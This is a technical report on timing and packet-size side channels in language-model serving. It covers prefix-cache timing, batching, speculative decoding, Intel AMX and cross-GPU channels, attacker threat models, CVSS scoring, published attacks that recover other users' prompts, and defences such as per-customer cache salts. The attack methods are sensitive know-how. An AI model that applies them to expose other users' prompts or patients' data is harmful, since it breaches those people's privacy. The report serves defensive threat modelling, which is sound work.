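# Threat models for timing attacks on AI accelerators: remote users, network eavesdroppers and co-located processes

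## How the running time of an AI system can give away secrets

A side channel leaks secret information through by-products of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, rather than through its output. In a timing side channel, an operation takes longer or shorter depending on something that should stay secret. AI systems contain several such operations. For example, the delay before a chatbot starts its answer can depend on whether somebody else recently sent a similar prompt, and the pace of the answer can depend on its content. A threat model specifies which attackers a system must withstand and what they can do, including who could measure these times. Researchers have studied four kinds of attacker: a remote user of the service, an eavesdropper on the network, a program on the same machine or graphics chip, and a program that takes turns with the victim's program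 on one processor core.

A library shows the principle. A reader asks at the desk for a book that staff normally fetch from the basement, which takes ten minutes. If the librarian hands it over in ten seconds, the book was already upstairs, and somebody else has probably asked for it that day. Staff keep recently used books near the desk to save time, so the short wait reveals information about other borrowers even though the librarian says nothing about them.

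The classic case in computing is the cryptographer Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, which showed that timings alone could expose an entire secret key. The systems in the title raise a known number to a secret power. Simple software for this works through the binary digits of the secret exponent and performs an extra multiplication only when the digit is 1. An attacker with timings for many known messages can recover the digits in order. For each guess at the next digit, the attacker calculates how long the steps so far should have taken for each message and subtracts that from the measured total. The leftover times vary less after a correct guess than after a wrong one, because the times subtracted after a wrong guess are unrelated to what the machine did.

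Kocher tried the statistical step on a 120 MHz Pentium. One full operation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 0.24 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the total. With 250 timings, the comparison favoured the correct step over an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. The obvious remedy is to make every operation take the same time, but Kocher thought this hard to achieve because compilers, memory caches and the processor's own instructions all introduce variation. Fixed-time code also has to run as slowly as its slowest case. AI providers face the same trade-off between speed and secrecy, because most of the leaks in their systems come from techniques that make the average request faster.

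Running time is one of several by-products of computation that can give away secrets. Attackers with physical access to a chip can also attach probes and record its power draw or radio emissions. Those attacks need different equipment and different defences, and this report does not cover them. It covers only running times and packet sizes, which software can measure or someone on the network path can record.

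### One chatbot request, stage by stage

A user's question normally leaves their device encrypted under TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind "https" addresses). Encryption hides the words but not their length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a small constant. The current TLS 1.3 specification, *RFC 9846* (Rescorla, 2026), describes the protocol as open to attacks that observe "the length and timing of encrypted packets", and leaves it to applications to add padding, meaningless bytes that disguise the true length. Timing can reveal even the padding, because the time a recipient takes to process a record may depend on how much of it is real content.

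The provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts the request in a queue. The server then uses batching, which runs tokens from several requests through the model in a single pass so that they share the pass's fixed overhead. Most current systems use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch after every pass and waiting ones can enter. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes the duration of one pass as α + Xδ, where α is the fixed overhead, X is the number of active requests and δ is the average work that each of them adds. For two open models on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, its predictions of the average gap between tokens were off by about 5% and 8%. In this model, one customer's delay depends on other customers' requests, because long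 prompts and answers elsewhere in the batch raise δ and more active requests raise X.

In the next stage, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values, so that it need not compute them again. Longer prompts take more time, unless part of the work has already been done. Many prompts begin alike, for instance with the same standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. A prefix cache keeps the keys and values from earlier requests, and when a new prompt starts with the same tokens, the server skips that part. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed the effect with a small open model on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. The first piece of the answer arrived after 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to read everything and after 32.8 milliseconds when the opening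 was in the cache. Supposedly uncached requests can hit the cache by accident and distort the comparison, so Addagada checked on the server that fewer than 5% of that group's tokens did so. The relative gap was even wider with different serving software on an Apple computer, so the effect is not limited to one program.

Prefix reuse is also the normal case on some services. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on request scheduling, analyses a workload in which 80.6% of requests reused at least 90% of their prompt from the cache, while 8.3% reused less than 5%. Switching the cache off to close the timing channel would make such a service much slower. What an attacker can learn depends on who shares the cache. Customers learn nothing new from a fast start if their prompts can only match their own earlier ones, but if everyone shares one cache, a fast start means that someone, possibly a stranger, has sent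 the same opening before.

In the next stage, decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the model reads the stored results for all the tokens before it, so Ramani and Tantawi estimate the time for the k-th token of an answer to an n-token prompt as β + γ(n + k), where β is the time to compute one token and γ is the time to fetch one stored entry from memory. Total time therefore rises with the length of the answer, which can depend on its content. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the number of tokens in a translation varies with the target language, so the total response time hints at which language the user asked for.

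Some speed-ups link content to time more directly. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes far less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and continues from there, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, note that the technique can double a model's speed. They also note that techniques that do less work on easy inputs create a new timing signal, whereas storing a model's numbers at lower precision or training a small model to imitate a large one does not, because it speeds up every input alike.

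Two model designs can leak information through their running time. A mixture of experts sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts, which a routing component chooses based on the input. If all experts are the same size and every token uses the same number of them, the choice need not change the total work. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) points to newer designs in which the size of the experts or the number used per token varies, so the routing affects the running time. An early-exit model stops computing once an intermediate layer reaches a sufficient confidence score. These scores tend to be higher for examples from the model's training data than for new ones, so an early exit can also hint that a record was in the training set.

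Finally, the server sends back the answer, which most chatbots stream by sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is generated, so that the user can start reading. Instead of a single response time, this produces a long series of packets, each with its own size and arrival time, and the gaps between packets reflect the timing of the decode stage. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) sorts the known side-channel attacks on chatbots into those that time text generation, those that time the cache, and those that infer token lengths from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

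### Accelerators, separate and built in

Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which providers run on accelerators, hardware built for that arithmetic. The most familiar kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a separate chip with its own fast memory that receives work from programs on the ordinary processor. Customers can share a GPU by sending requests to one serving program, which combines them in a batch, or by each running their own program on the chip. In both cases they compete for the chip's computing time and memory, so one customer's work can delay another's.

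The other kind is built into the ordinary processor. Intel has put a matrix unit called AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) into the cores, or independent computing engines, of its fourth, fifth and sixth generations of Xeon Scalable server processors. The unit holds small matrices in eight one-kilobyte registers and performs up to 1,024 multiply-and-add operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. Its instructions run as part of the core's normal stream, so data doesn't have to be sent to a separate device, which is much of AMX's appeal for running models without a GPU.

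The operating system lets programs take turns on a processor core, and each program finds the core's matrix unit in the state the previous one left it, including whether the unit has partly powered down to save energy. A program can therefore learn something about a victim on the same core by timing its own instructions, without seeing the victim's response. The attacker must already be running code on that core, which an ordinary chatbot user is not doing.

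### Signal and noise

An attacker has to infer the secret from timing measurements. Kocher described this as a signal detection problem, and the terms "signal" and "noise" are still used. The signal is the variation in measured time that the secret causes. Noise is variation from any other source, such as network congestion, other customers' requests, the operating system and the clock's imprecision.

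Suppose a server answers one kind of request in 200 milliseconds on average and another in 210, and noise gives individual times a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The two distributions overlap almost completely, so a single time of 207 milliseconds could easily belong to either. Averaging repeated measurements makes the two kinds of request easier to distinguish. The variances of independent measurements add, so if one measurement has standard deviation σ, the sum of n measurements has standard deviation σ√n, and their average has standard deviation σ/√n. After 100 repetitions, the standard deviation of the average is only 5 milliseconds, and the 10-millisecond gap becomes noticeable. Halving that standard deviation to 2.5 milliseconds takes 400 repetitions.

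Adding random delays is a weaker defence than it looks because, by the same rule, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, a system whose timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds can be broken with 1,000 measurements. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second makes the noise 100 times larger, so the attacker needs 10,000 times as many measurements, or ten million. That would defeat most attackers, but the average delay would have to be several seconds, which few users of an interactive service would tolerate.

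The square-root rule is a best case for the attacker because it assumes that the noise in each measurement is independent, which is often untrue on a busy server. Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day record of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services in which the burstiness of arriving requests changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. An attacker who times one kind of request during a quiet spell and the other during a rush will find a difference that has nothing to do with any secret, and averaging more measurements will not remove it. The attacker also has to be able to repeat the measurement. Users timing their own requests can resend them, but an eavesdropper cannot make a stranger repeat a conversation.

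Language models nonetheless generally show larger timing differences than most software, which makes them easier to attack. Carlini and Nasr observe that classical timing attacks rely on differences of microseconds, which network delays easily hide, whereas a large model can spend a fraction of a second on a single token. Addagada measured a difference of 117 milliseconds between cached and uncached prompts. Some gaps are much smaller. In an early-exit language model that Kalyanapu and colleagues ran on AMX, response times for inputs from the training data and for other inputs formed two distributions about 500,000 clock cycles apart, which is well under a millisecond on a server processor.

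How much an attacker learns also depends on the smallest unit of the victim's work that an observation can single out. The total response time merges every stage described above into one number. The delay before the first token isolates the early part, but in Ramani and Tantawi's breakdown it still combines the wait in the queue, the reading of the prompt and one step of generation. The gaps between streamed packets single out a token or a small group of tokens. One recorded answer contains many gaps, which partly makes up for the lack of repetition; the answers in Carlini and Nasr's tests ran to 150 tokens. A program that shares a core with the victim can observe even smaller units. By timing its own matrix operations, it can tell whether the victim used the matrix unit a moment earlier, which in an early-exit model can reveal a single internal decision to stop or go on.

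## Stating who the attacker is and what they can do

A threat model for timing leaks starts with a written description of the attacker, because a program on the victim's processor core and a stranger on the same Wi-Fi can time very different things. The description should cover the secret the attacker wants, their position relative to the victim's computation, their privileges on the machine, their control over the inputs, their knowledge of the model and its software, the number of observations they get, and how busy the system is. Each statement should be specific enough that other people could check it and find it false.

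A hypothetical clinic offers patients an assistant for questions about symptoms and medication. It rents an inference service from a provider that runs models for many customers and has fine-tuned the assistant's model on some of the clinic's past records. The clinic wants to protect three secrets: the topic of a patient's question, the wording of a prompt, and whether the training data included a particular patient's record. Leaking the last can harm a patient even if the text of the record stays hidden. For example, if the provider used only cancer patients' records, anyone who confirms that a patient's record was in the training data learns that patient's diagnosis.

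### Naming the secret

An attacker's success is easiest to check when the secret is posed as a question with a definite answer, as in Carlini and Nasr's threat model. A user tosses a coin to decide whether to send a message that has some property or one that lacks it. The attacker sees only when the encrypted pieces of the answer arrive, and succeeds by guessing correctly more than half the time. The property can be broad, such as whether the message asks for medical advice, or narrow, such as whether it contains a certain number. The coin toss makes both cases equally common, unlike in real traffic. If one patient in a hundred asks about a given topic, an attacker who is right 90% of the time, whether or not the message is about that topic, will raise about eleven false alarms for every correct one.

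Describing the attacker's goal as "the wording of a prompt" is still too vague, because an attacker might want to reconstruct unknown text, pick the right text from a list or confirm a single guess. Addagada shows how much these goals differ in difficulty for a prefix cache that matches prompts in blocks of 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an unknown block has about 10^83 possible contents, so nobody can reconstruct it by trial, but confirming one guess takes a single request. If the clinic's prompts follow a fixed form with one blank for the patient's condition, an attacker who knows the form only has to guess the blank. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both attackers had the same goal and started with the same knowledge.

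### Four positions

Kalyanapu and colleagues consider three attackers in their paper on AMX. The remote user has ordinary access to a service and times the answers to their own requests. The network eavesdropper records the size and timing of someone else's encrypted packets without decrypting them. The same-core attacker runs an unprivileged program that takes turns with the victim's program on one processor core and times its own matrix operations.

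For models that run on GPUs, these three categories omit the co-tenant, an attacker whose program runs on the same GPU or machine as the victim's but not necessarily on the same core. A GPU takes work from programs on any core, so a co-tenant's program can compete with the victim's for the GPU or for memory without sharing a core with it. A co-tenant also needs no account with the victim's service and is therefore not a remote user.

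The attacker doesn't need to share a GPU with the victim. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker and victim had separate GPUs in one server. Both GPUs exchanged data with the server's main memory through the same memory controller, so the attacker's reads slowed down while the victim's model was generating an answer. The length of each slowdown indicated the length of the answer. Across five models, estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of up to 0.99, where 1 means a perfect ordering. When a model's refusals were reliably shorter than its answers, the attacker could also detect refusals, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers) of up to 95.5%.

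Papers on prefix caches use "tenant" differently. Addagada's "adversarial tenant" is a remote user, an ordinary customer who can send requests and time the replies but has no access to GPU memory or the operating system. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) distinguishes attacks through hardware or operating-system resources that programs share from attacks through the serving software's cache. Only the first kind requires the attacker to run code on the machine.

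The table lists which attacker positions could, in principle, reach each of the clinic's secrets. It does not cover whether anyone has done so, or how well.

| Position | Topic of a question | Wording of a prompt | Record in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote user | Only by confirming a guess at the wording | Yes, if customers share a prefix cache | Yes, if the model runs faster on familiar inputs and the attacker has the record |
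| Network eavesdropper | Yes, from packet sizes and times | Can tell candidate wordings apart; more if they control part of the prompt | Only if someone else submits the record |
| Co-tenant | A hint at most, from the length of the answer | A hint at most, from the length of the answer | Not from the length of the answer |
| Same-core attacker | A hint at most, from internal decisions such as the choice of expert | Whether the server reused stored results, but not the words | Yes, if the model exits early or routes familiar inputs differently, and the attacker has the record |

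The clinic cannot tell which rows apply to it, because only the provider knows whether customers share a prefix cache, whether other customers' programs run on the same machines, and whether the model uses GPUs or AMX. If the model runs entirely on GPUs, the AMX leak does not apply.

### Privileges, control and knowledge

Attackers in the same position can have different privileges. Song and colleagues' attacker has no administrator rights and cannot read the hardware's performance counters, and Kalyanapu and colleagues' same-core attacker is equally unprivileged. But Kalyanapu and colleagues also saw AMX's wake-up delays when the victim ran inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that Intel designed to keep programs secret even from the machine's operating system. People use enclaves because they don't trust whoever runs the machine, so a threat model for an enclave has to include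 an attacker with full administrator rights.

Attackers are passive or active depending on whether they control any of the model's input. Carlini and Nasr's passive attacker watches the encrypted traffic between a user and a model without changing it. This could be a malicious internet provider, someone who has broken into a router along the way, or someone on the same wireless network. Their active attacker also controls part of what the user's device sends to the model, but still sees only the timing of the reply. Their example is a company whose research tool calls another firm's model in the background. The company writes the template around the user's text, while the text itself stays on the user's device. An outside firm that wrote the clinic's prompt template and could also watch its traffic would be in the same situation.

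The distinction between passive and active attackers applies at every position. Song and colleagues' co-tenant is passive when estimating answer lengths, because it sends the victim nothing. The same-core attacker who tests for training data is active. In the threat model that Kalyanapu and colleagues restated in 2026, this attacker submits the record in question and then times the matrix unit, and no other user takes part. Their result is therefore relevant to the clinic's training records, but it doesn't show that a same-core attacker can follow a patient's conversation.

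Published attacks also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Carlini and Nasr assume an attacker who can send the service as many queries as they can afford but cannot see its internals. Kalyanapu and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the model's weights but does know which software library it uses and how that library routes inputs or exits early. They add in their conference slides that the attacker needs no knowledge of the training data, although the attacker must have the record they are asking about.

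Some assumptions help the attacker a great deal. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studies an eavesdropper who wants to know which model a user is talking to or what kind of prompt they sent. This eavesdropper has labelled recordings of every candidate and knows where each conversation begins and ends, and the right answer is always among the candidates. A complete list of topics would be hard to draw up for the clinic, because patients can ask about anything. Boundaries can also be hard to find. Song and colleagues' attacker had to find them in a continuous series of measurements, and failed at that step for about a third of the victim processes on which they tried the whole attack.

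### Observations and load

A threat model that allows the attacker one observation of the victim should also state how many observations the attacker makes in preparation. Carlini and Nasr's eavesdropper can query the service before the attack and record, for instance, 100 replies to each candidate prompt, then may see the victim's conversation only once. Song and colleagues likewise calibrated on one run of the victim's program and applied the result to another.

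The pattern of system activity can matter as much as the amount. Song and colleagues saw a clear signal when the victim's model wrote steadily to main memory, as it does when part of its data does not fit on the GPU. With a production serving system that moved data in bursts, they could not distinguish the leak from chance. A provider could therefore open or close this channel by changing its serving software, without changing who shares the machine.

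Filled in for one attacker, the clinic's description might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Secret | Whether a patient's question is about pregnancy |
| Position | Network eavesdropper on the clinic's guest Wi-Fi |
| Privileges | None on the patient's phone or the provider's servers |
| Control over inputs | None (passive) |
| Knowledge | Which assistant the clinic uses; can ask it questions and record the traffic |
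| Observations | Many of their own conversations, one of each patient's |
| Load | Normal daytime traffic at the provider, which the attacker cannot influence |

The clinic's network staff can check the position, and the provider can check the load. A complete threat model describes every attacker it covers in this way and lists those it leaves out. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising a model's layout in GPU memory so that thieves cannot copy the model, excludes timing attacks because it says they reveal only coarse properties such as the model's size. It also assumes that the computer hosting the GPU is secure. From these statements, a reader can tell that the defence was not built to stop a same-core attacker.

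### What a severity score records

Many security teams already describe attackers with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software and hardware flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains it. Its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), has an attack-vector field with four values: network, adjacent (such as on the same Wi-Fi), local and physical. A separate field gives the privileges the attacker needs beforehand: none, low (an ordinary user's) or high (an administrator's).

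The CVSS fields cover part of the checklist. A remote user counts as a network attacker, and an eavesdropper as network or adjacent, depending on where they listen. But a co-tenant and a same-core attacker are both scored as local with low privileges, although the first needs a program somewhere on the server and the second needs time on a particular core. Version 4.0 has a field for special deployment conditions, but it records only that such conditions exist. FIRST also tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and the target system well, so scores don't reflect differences in knowledge. The complexity field excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes, and no field measures noise. An attack that works on the first try can therefore get the same score as one that needs thousands of measurements on a quiet server. CVSS is meant to rank flaws by severity,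 and a team that needs a threat model has to add the missing items itself.

Scorers can also disagree about a single flaw. Versions of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, had a timing leak in the prefix cache before 0.9.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, rates it 2.6 out of 10, or low, with high attack complexity. CVSS 4.0 bases attack complexity only on the security measures an attacker must defeat, and lists deployment conditions separately. Cybersecurity Help's *Information Exposure Through Timing Discrepancy in vLLM* (2026) gives the flaw low complexity with special conditions present, while Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-46570 vllm* gives it high complexity and no special conditions. Cybersecurity Help's rating fits these definitions better, because a shared cache is a deployment condition, not a defence.

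### "Local", "remote" and unnamed secrets

The most common fault in descriptions of attackers is to stop at "local" or "remote", since each word covers attackers with different abilities. Kalyanapu and colleagues use "local" for a program on the victim's core. Pouryousef and colleagues use "passive local observer" for a network eavesdropper who runs nothing on the victim's machine. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), which studies language models on personal computers, uses "local process" for any program under the same user account, such as a browser extension. "Remote" covers both a customer who chooses every prompt and an eavesdropper who chooses none.

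The attacker's privileges can go unstated in the same way. Intel scored the privileges required for one of its flaws as high, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Intel Corporation as of 03/18/2026* (2026). Analysts at the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, scored them as low because a "local attacker typically implies some privilege level needed", inferring the attacker's rights from a word about location. Descriptions for a general audience can omit the attacker's position entirely. NC State's press release on the AMX work, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025), describes an attacker "with access to a server". The clinic might take that to mean any customer of its provider, but the main attack requires a program on the same core.

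The other common fault is not saying what secret the attacker could learn. Intel's *2025.1 IPU* (2025), an advisory on a processor flaw, says the flaw "may allow information disclosure" to a logged-in user with local access, but not what information or whose. OSV's entry for the vLLM flaw says the timing differences are large enough to exploit, but not what an attacker would learn from them. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570*, on the same flaw, is more useful to the clinic because it says that a cache match can reveal other users' prompts and that the attacker needs user-level access to the vLLM server. The clinic can then ask its provider who else has that access.

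## A remote user who times their own requests

A remote user needs only an account and a clock to carry out a timing attack. When customers share a prefix cache, the user can learn about other people's prompts by timing the responses to their own requests. If a response starts quickly for a prompt opening the user has never sent, someone else has sent that opening recently.

The opening of the user's prompt has to match the other customer's exactly. Addagada explains that the cache's label for each block of tokens depends on the block before it, so a match always starts at the first token and ends at the first block that differs. With blocks of 16 tokens, two prompts that first differ at token 1,990 have about 124 blocks in common, and two that differ at token 5 have none. The layout of a prompt therefore affects how much it exposes. If the clinic's prompts began with a patient number, different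 patients' prompts would never match, but if they begin with two pages of standard instructions, nearly everything matches except the patient's details at the end. Freely written chat messages rarely match, while filled-in forms and prompts from coding assistants with long fixed instructions often do.

A match shows that some customer who shares the cache sent the text. As Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling*, it does not reveal which account sent it, and the test works only while the server still holds the stored results. A match on the clinic's form with "pregnancy" in the blank shows that some patient asked about pregnancy. If the form also contains the patient's name before that blank, the match shows which patient asked.

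### The published attacks

Three papers from 2024 and early 2025 showed that a remote user could exploit these time differences. At the time, several commercial services still shared caches between customers.

EarlyBird (2024) used a classifier to tell cached from uncached prompts. Abu Bakar (2026) reports in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* that the classifier recognised 99% of cached prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of uncached ones. EarlyBird recovered text token by token, using about 113 queries per token, and relied on caches that could match single tokens. According to Addagada, version 0.26 of vLLM no longer allows single-token matching and by default matches blocks of 16 tokens, which protects free text but not forms with one blank to guess.

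PromptPeek (2025) reconstructed prompts on SGLang, another open-source serving program, by observing the order in which the attacker's own answers came back. That order depends on what is in the cache because SGLang can serve requests with the longest cached match first. Abu Bakar notes that the attack recovered less text with more than about 200 simultaneous users, because the GPU ran short of memory and discarded stored results sooner. Addagada reports a success rate of 99 to 100% for PromptPeek but describes the task as picking the victim's prompt from a known list, so that figure is a poor guide to how well the attack recovers unknown text.

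InputSnatch (2024) targeted prompts with a known structure. Abu Bakar reports that it extracted 62% of the targets in its medical setting exactly. Addagada specifies that this figure is for disease names and that the rate for symptom descriptions was 13.5%, under realistic limits on time and number of requests. Disease names come from a fairly short list, whereas patients can describe symptoms in many ways. InputSnatch also attacked semantic caches, which return a stored answer to anyone who asks a sufficiently similar question. Its success rate against them ranged from 43% to 100% across thirteen areas of law.

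*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reran two of these attacks on undefended SGLang servers. EarlyBird had to identify the first token of a hidden word from 467 candidates, and InputSnatch had to identify a patient's name and condition from lists of 500 each. On a model with 14 billion parameters, EarlyBird succeeded in 92.4% of cases and InputSnatch in 59.4%. The rates fell to 33.4% and 34.2% with 8 billion parameters, and to 6.2% and zero with 1.8 billion. The smallest model processes a prompt so quickly that skipping the cached part saves too little time to detect.

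### Model size, prompt length and hardware

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The timing gap between cached and uncached prompts grew with model size and the length of the shared opening, and larger models showed a visible gap at shorter openings. Addagada's measurements fit this pattern. A cached answer took 22% of the normal time to start when the shared opening was 2,119 tokens long, and 37% when it was 1,447 tokens long.

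A cache match saved less time on Nvidia's H100 than on the older A100, because a model with 7 billion parameters read uncached prompts much faster on the H100. Load reduced the timing difference more. As Pennas and colleagues sent more requests per second, waiting and batching came to account for most of the delay, and at high rates the times for cached and uncached prompts overlapped almost completely on both GPUs.

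### Timing a busy server

Abu Bakar's study from September 2026 measured how well an ordinary customer of a live server could tell cached prompts from uncached ones under added load. The server ran vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia GB10 chip, and real users kept sending requests throughout. Abu Bakar added the load with "workers", programs that send a stream of unrelated requests.

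The measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. A d of 0 means the averages are equal. At a d of 1, the two groups of times still overlap considerably, and at 3 or more they hardly overlap.

| Server | Workers added | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one GPU, pilot | 4 | 1.13 | 0.21 |
| vLLM, one GPU, main test | 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
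| vLLM, two GPUs | 4 | 3.42 | 0.51 |
| SGLang, one GPU | 4 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| SGLang, two GPUs | 4 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

In the main test, the cached prompt was the faster of a pair 79% of the time before the extra load was added and 63% after, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all of the drop came with the first two workers. With four and eight workers, d fell further, to 0.14 and 0.08, but these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The SGLang results are inconclusive because neither difference was statistically significant and SGLang shared its GPUs with the live vLLM service, so they were already busy in the "before" condition.

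More load did not always weaken the signal. In 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied the share of time that artificial requests overlapped with the attacker's. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen cached prompt looks more "cached" than a randomly chosen uncached one, fell from 0.65 without added load to 0.53 at about 61% overlap, then rose to 0.57 when the overlap was almost complete. The conditions ranked in the same order when they alternated in short rounds, so a slow change in real traffic is an unlikely explanation. Abu Bakar suspects that intermittent load weakens the signal most because the server's state changes between measurements. Fluctuation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted the loss of signal better than the share of time with any overlap did, which supports this explanation.

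Repeating the measurement helps the attacker, but much less under load. Without added load, a single comparison gave the right answer 69.5% of the time, and a majority vote over nine independent comparisons would raise that to 89.5%. At 61% overlap, nine comparisons would raise it only from 52.5% to 56.2%. Independent repeats are also hard to get in a real attack. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker's request can itself put the tested text in the cache, so a faster second response may reflect only the first attempt.

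Even the figures without added load were unstable. On the same server, d with no workers ranged from 1.13 in the pilot to 0.25 in a later test, probably because real traffic differed. A success rate measured on a quiet laboratory server is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a particular service at a particular hour. Abu Bakar tested only one model and one type of chip. He also warns against treating load as a defence, since every service has quiet periods and an attacker can wait for one.

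*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, November 2026) gives a stronger reason not to rely on load. Serving programs work through their queue in steps and never sit idle while requests are waiting, so when a cache match lets one request skip some work, every request behind it moves forward. On an otherwise idle server with an Nvidia L40S, a match on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect the match from the timing of their other requests, even though those contain unrelated text. The attack depends on which step a request finishes in, so ordinary queueing delays disturb it much less.

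Sun and Xiao measured success as an "advantage", the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering that when it is not. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1. When they replayed a public record of real traffic at up to half of the server's capacity, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The usual measurement, the delay of the matching request itself, was so noisy at a quarter and half of capacity that it gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens. At three quarters of capacity the attacker's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had already discarded the victim's stored results.

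Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service, and their attacker already knew the exact text and only wanted to confirm that someone had sent it. When four servers took requests in turn regardless of what each had stored, a single attempt at a 1,024-token text did little better than guessing. Because of false alarms, Sun and Xiao estimate that a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in a hundred is in the cache, but this lower bound drops to 14% if only one in a thousand is.

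### Which commercial services share a cache

Customers cannot see a provider's cache, but they can test for one by timing requests from their own accounts. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 services this way in September and October 2024. For each service, they compared response times for entirely new prompts with those for prompts that began with text another of their accounts had just sent. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce it less than once in a hundred million tests. Eight services cached prompts, and seven shared the cache between unrelated customers.

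Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. The table compares the 2024 results with the boundaries that Pennas and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Sun and Xiao reported in 2026, based on the providers' documentation. An embedding model, which appears twice in the table, turns text into a list of numbers for search.

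| Service | Who shared a cache in the 2024 test | Boundary reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All customers (embedding model); one organisation (chat model) | Organisation |
| Microsoft Azure | All customers (embedding model) | Subscription |
| Fireworks | All customers | Account |
| Anthropic | One organisation | Workspace, or organisation through Amazon or Google |
| Amazon Bedrock | No caching found | Account |
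| Google | No caching found | Project |
| Deep Infra, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate | All customers | None given |

A test from late 2025 supports some of the documentation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between separate accounts that used OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. Sharing appeared when requests went to the same providers through OpenRouter, a relay that passes its customers' requests on to many model providers. By default, OpenRouter forwards requests under its own account, so the provider treats them as one customer's and lets them share a cache. The sharing stopped when the test accounts supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter.

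Only the Fireworks result came from timing: answers to cached prompts started after 386 milliseconds on average, against 428 for uncached ones. Groq and OpenAI revealed the sharing by reporting in each response how many tokens came from the cache. The overlap was complete at Groq but appeared in only 4.8% of OpenAI requests. Timing can also be misleading, since in one direct test at Groq, answers that used the cache were slower on average than those that did not.

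Sun and colleagues published a broader test of OpenRouter in August 2026. They found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, which together carried about a third of the traffic in their sample. They too relied mainly on reported token counts, so hiding response times would not have closed the leak. They also found a structural cause, which is that Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces. A relay with more than 100 customers therefore cannot give each one its own, and some of them will share a cache unless the relay separates them itself.

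The clinic can have the same problem without a relay. If its assistant sends every patient's question under one account, the provider's boundary separates the clinic from other businesses but does not separate its patients from each other.

### Separate caches for each customer

The most direct defence is to stop one customer's prompts from matching another's. Serving software can do this by adding a secret value, or salt, to the label of each customer's cached blocks, so that identical text gets a different label for each customer. Addagada's version, KVGov, computes the salted label in about 1.3 microseconds. vLLM supports salts, but Pennas and colleagues point out that it does not separate customers unless the operator turns the feature on.

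The main drawback of separate caches is that the server has to repeat work. In Yan and Zhang's tests with ordinary public prompts, separate caches raised the median time to first token by 44 to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model. On the 8-billion-parameter model under heavy load, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. Pennas and colleagues found almost no loss from separate caches when users repeated only their own prompts, but when users' prompts resembled only each other's, the rate of cache matches fell to zero.

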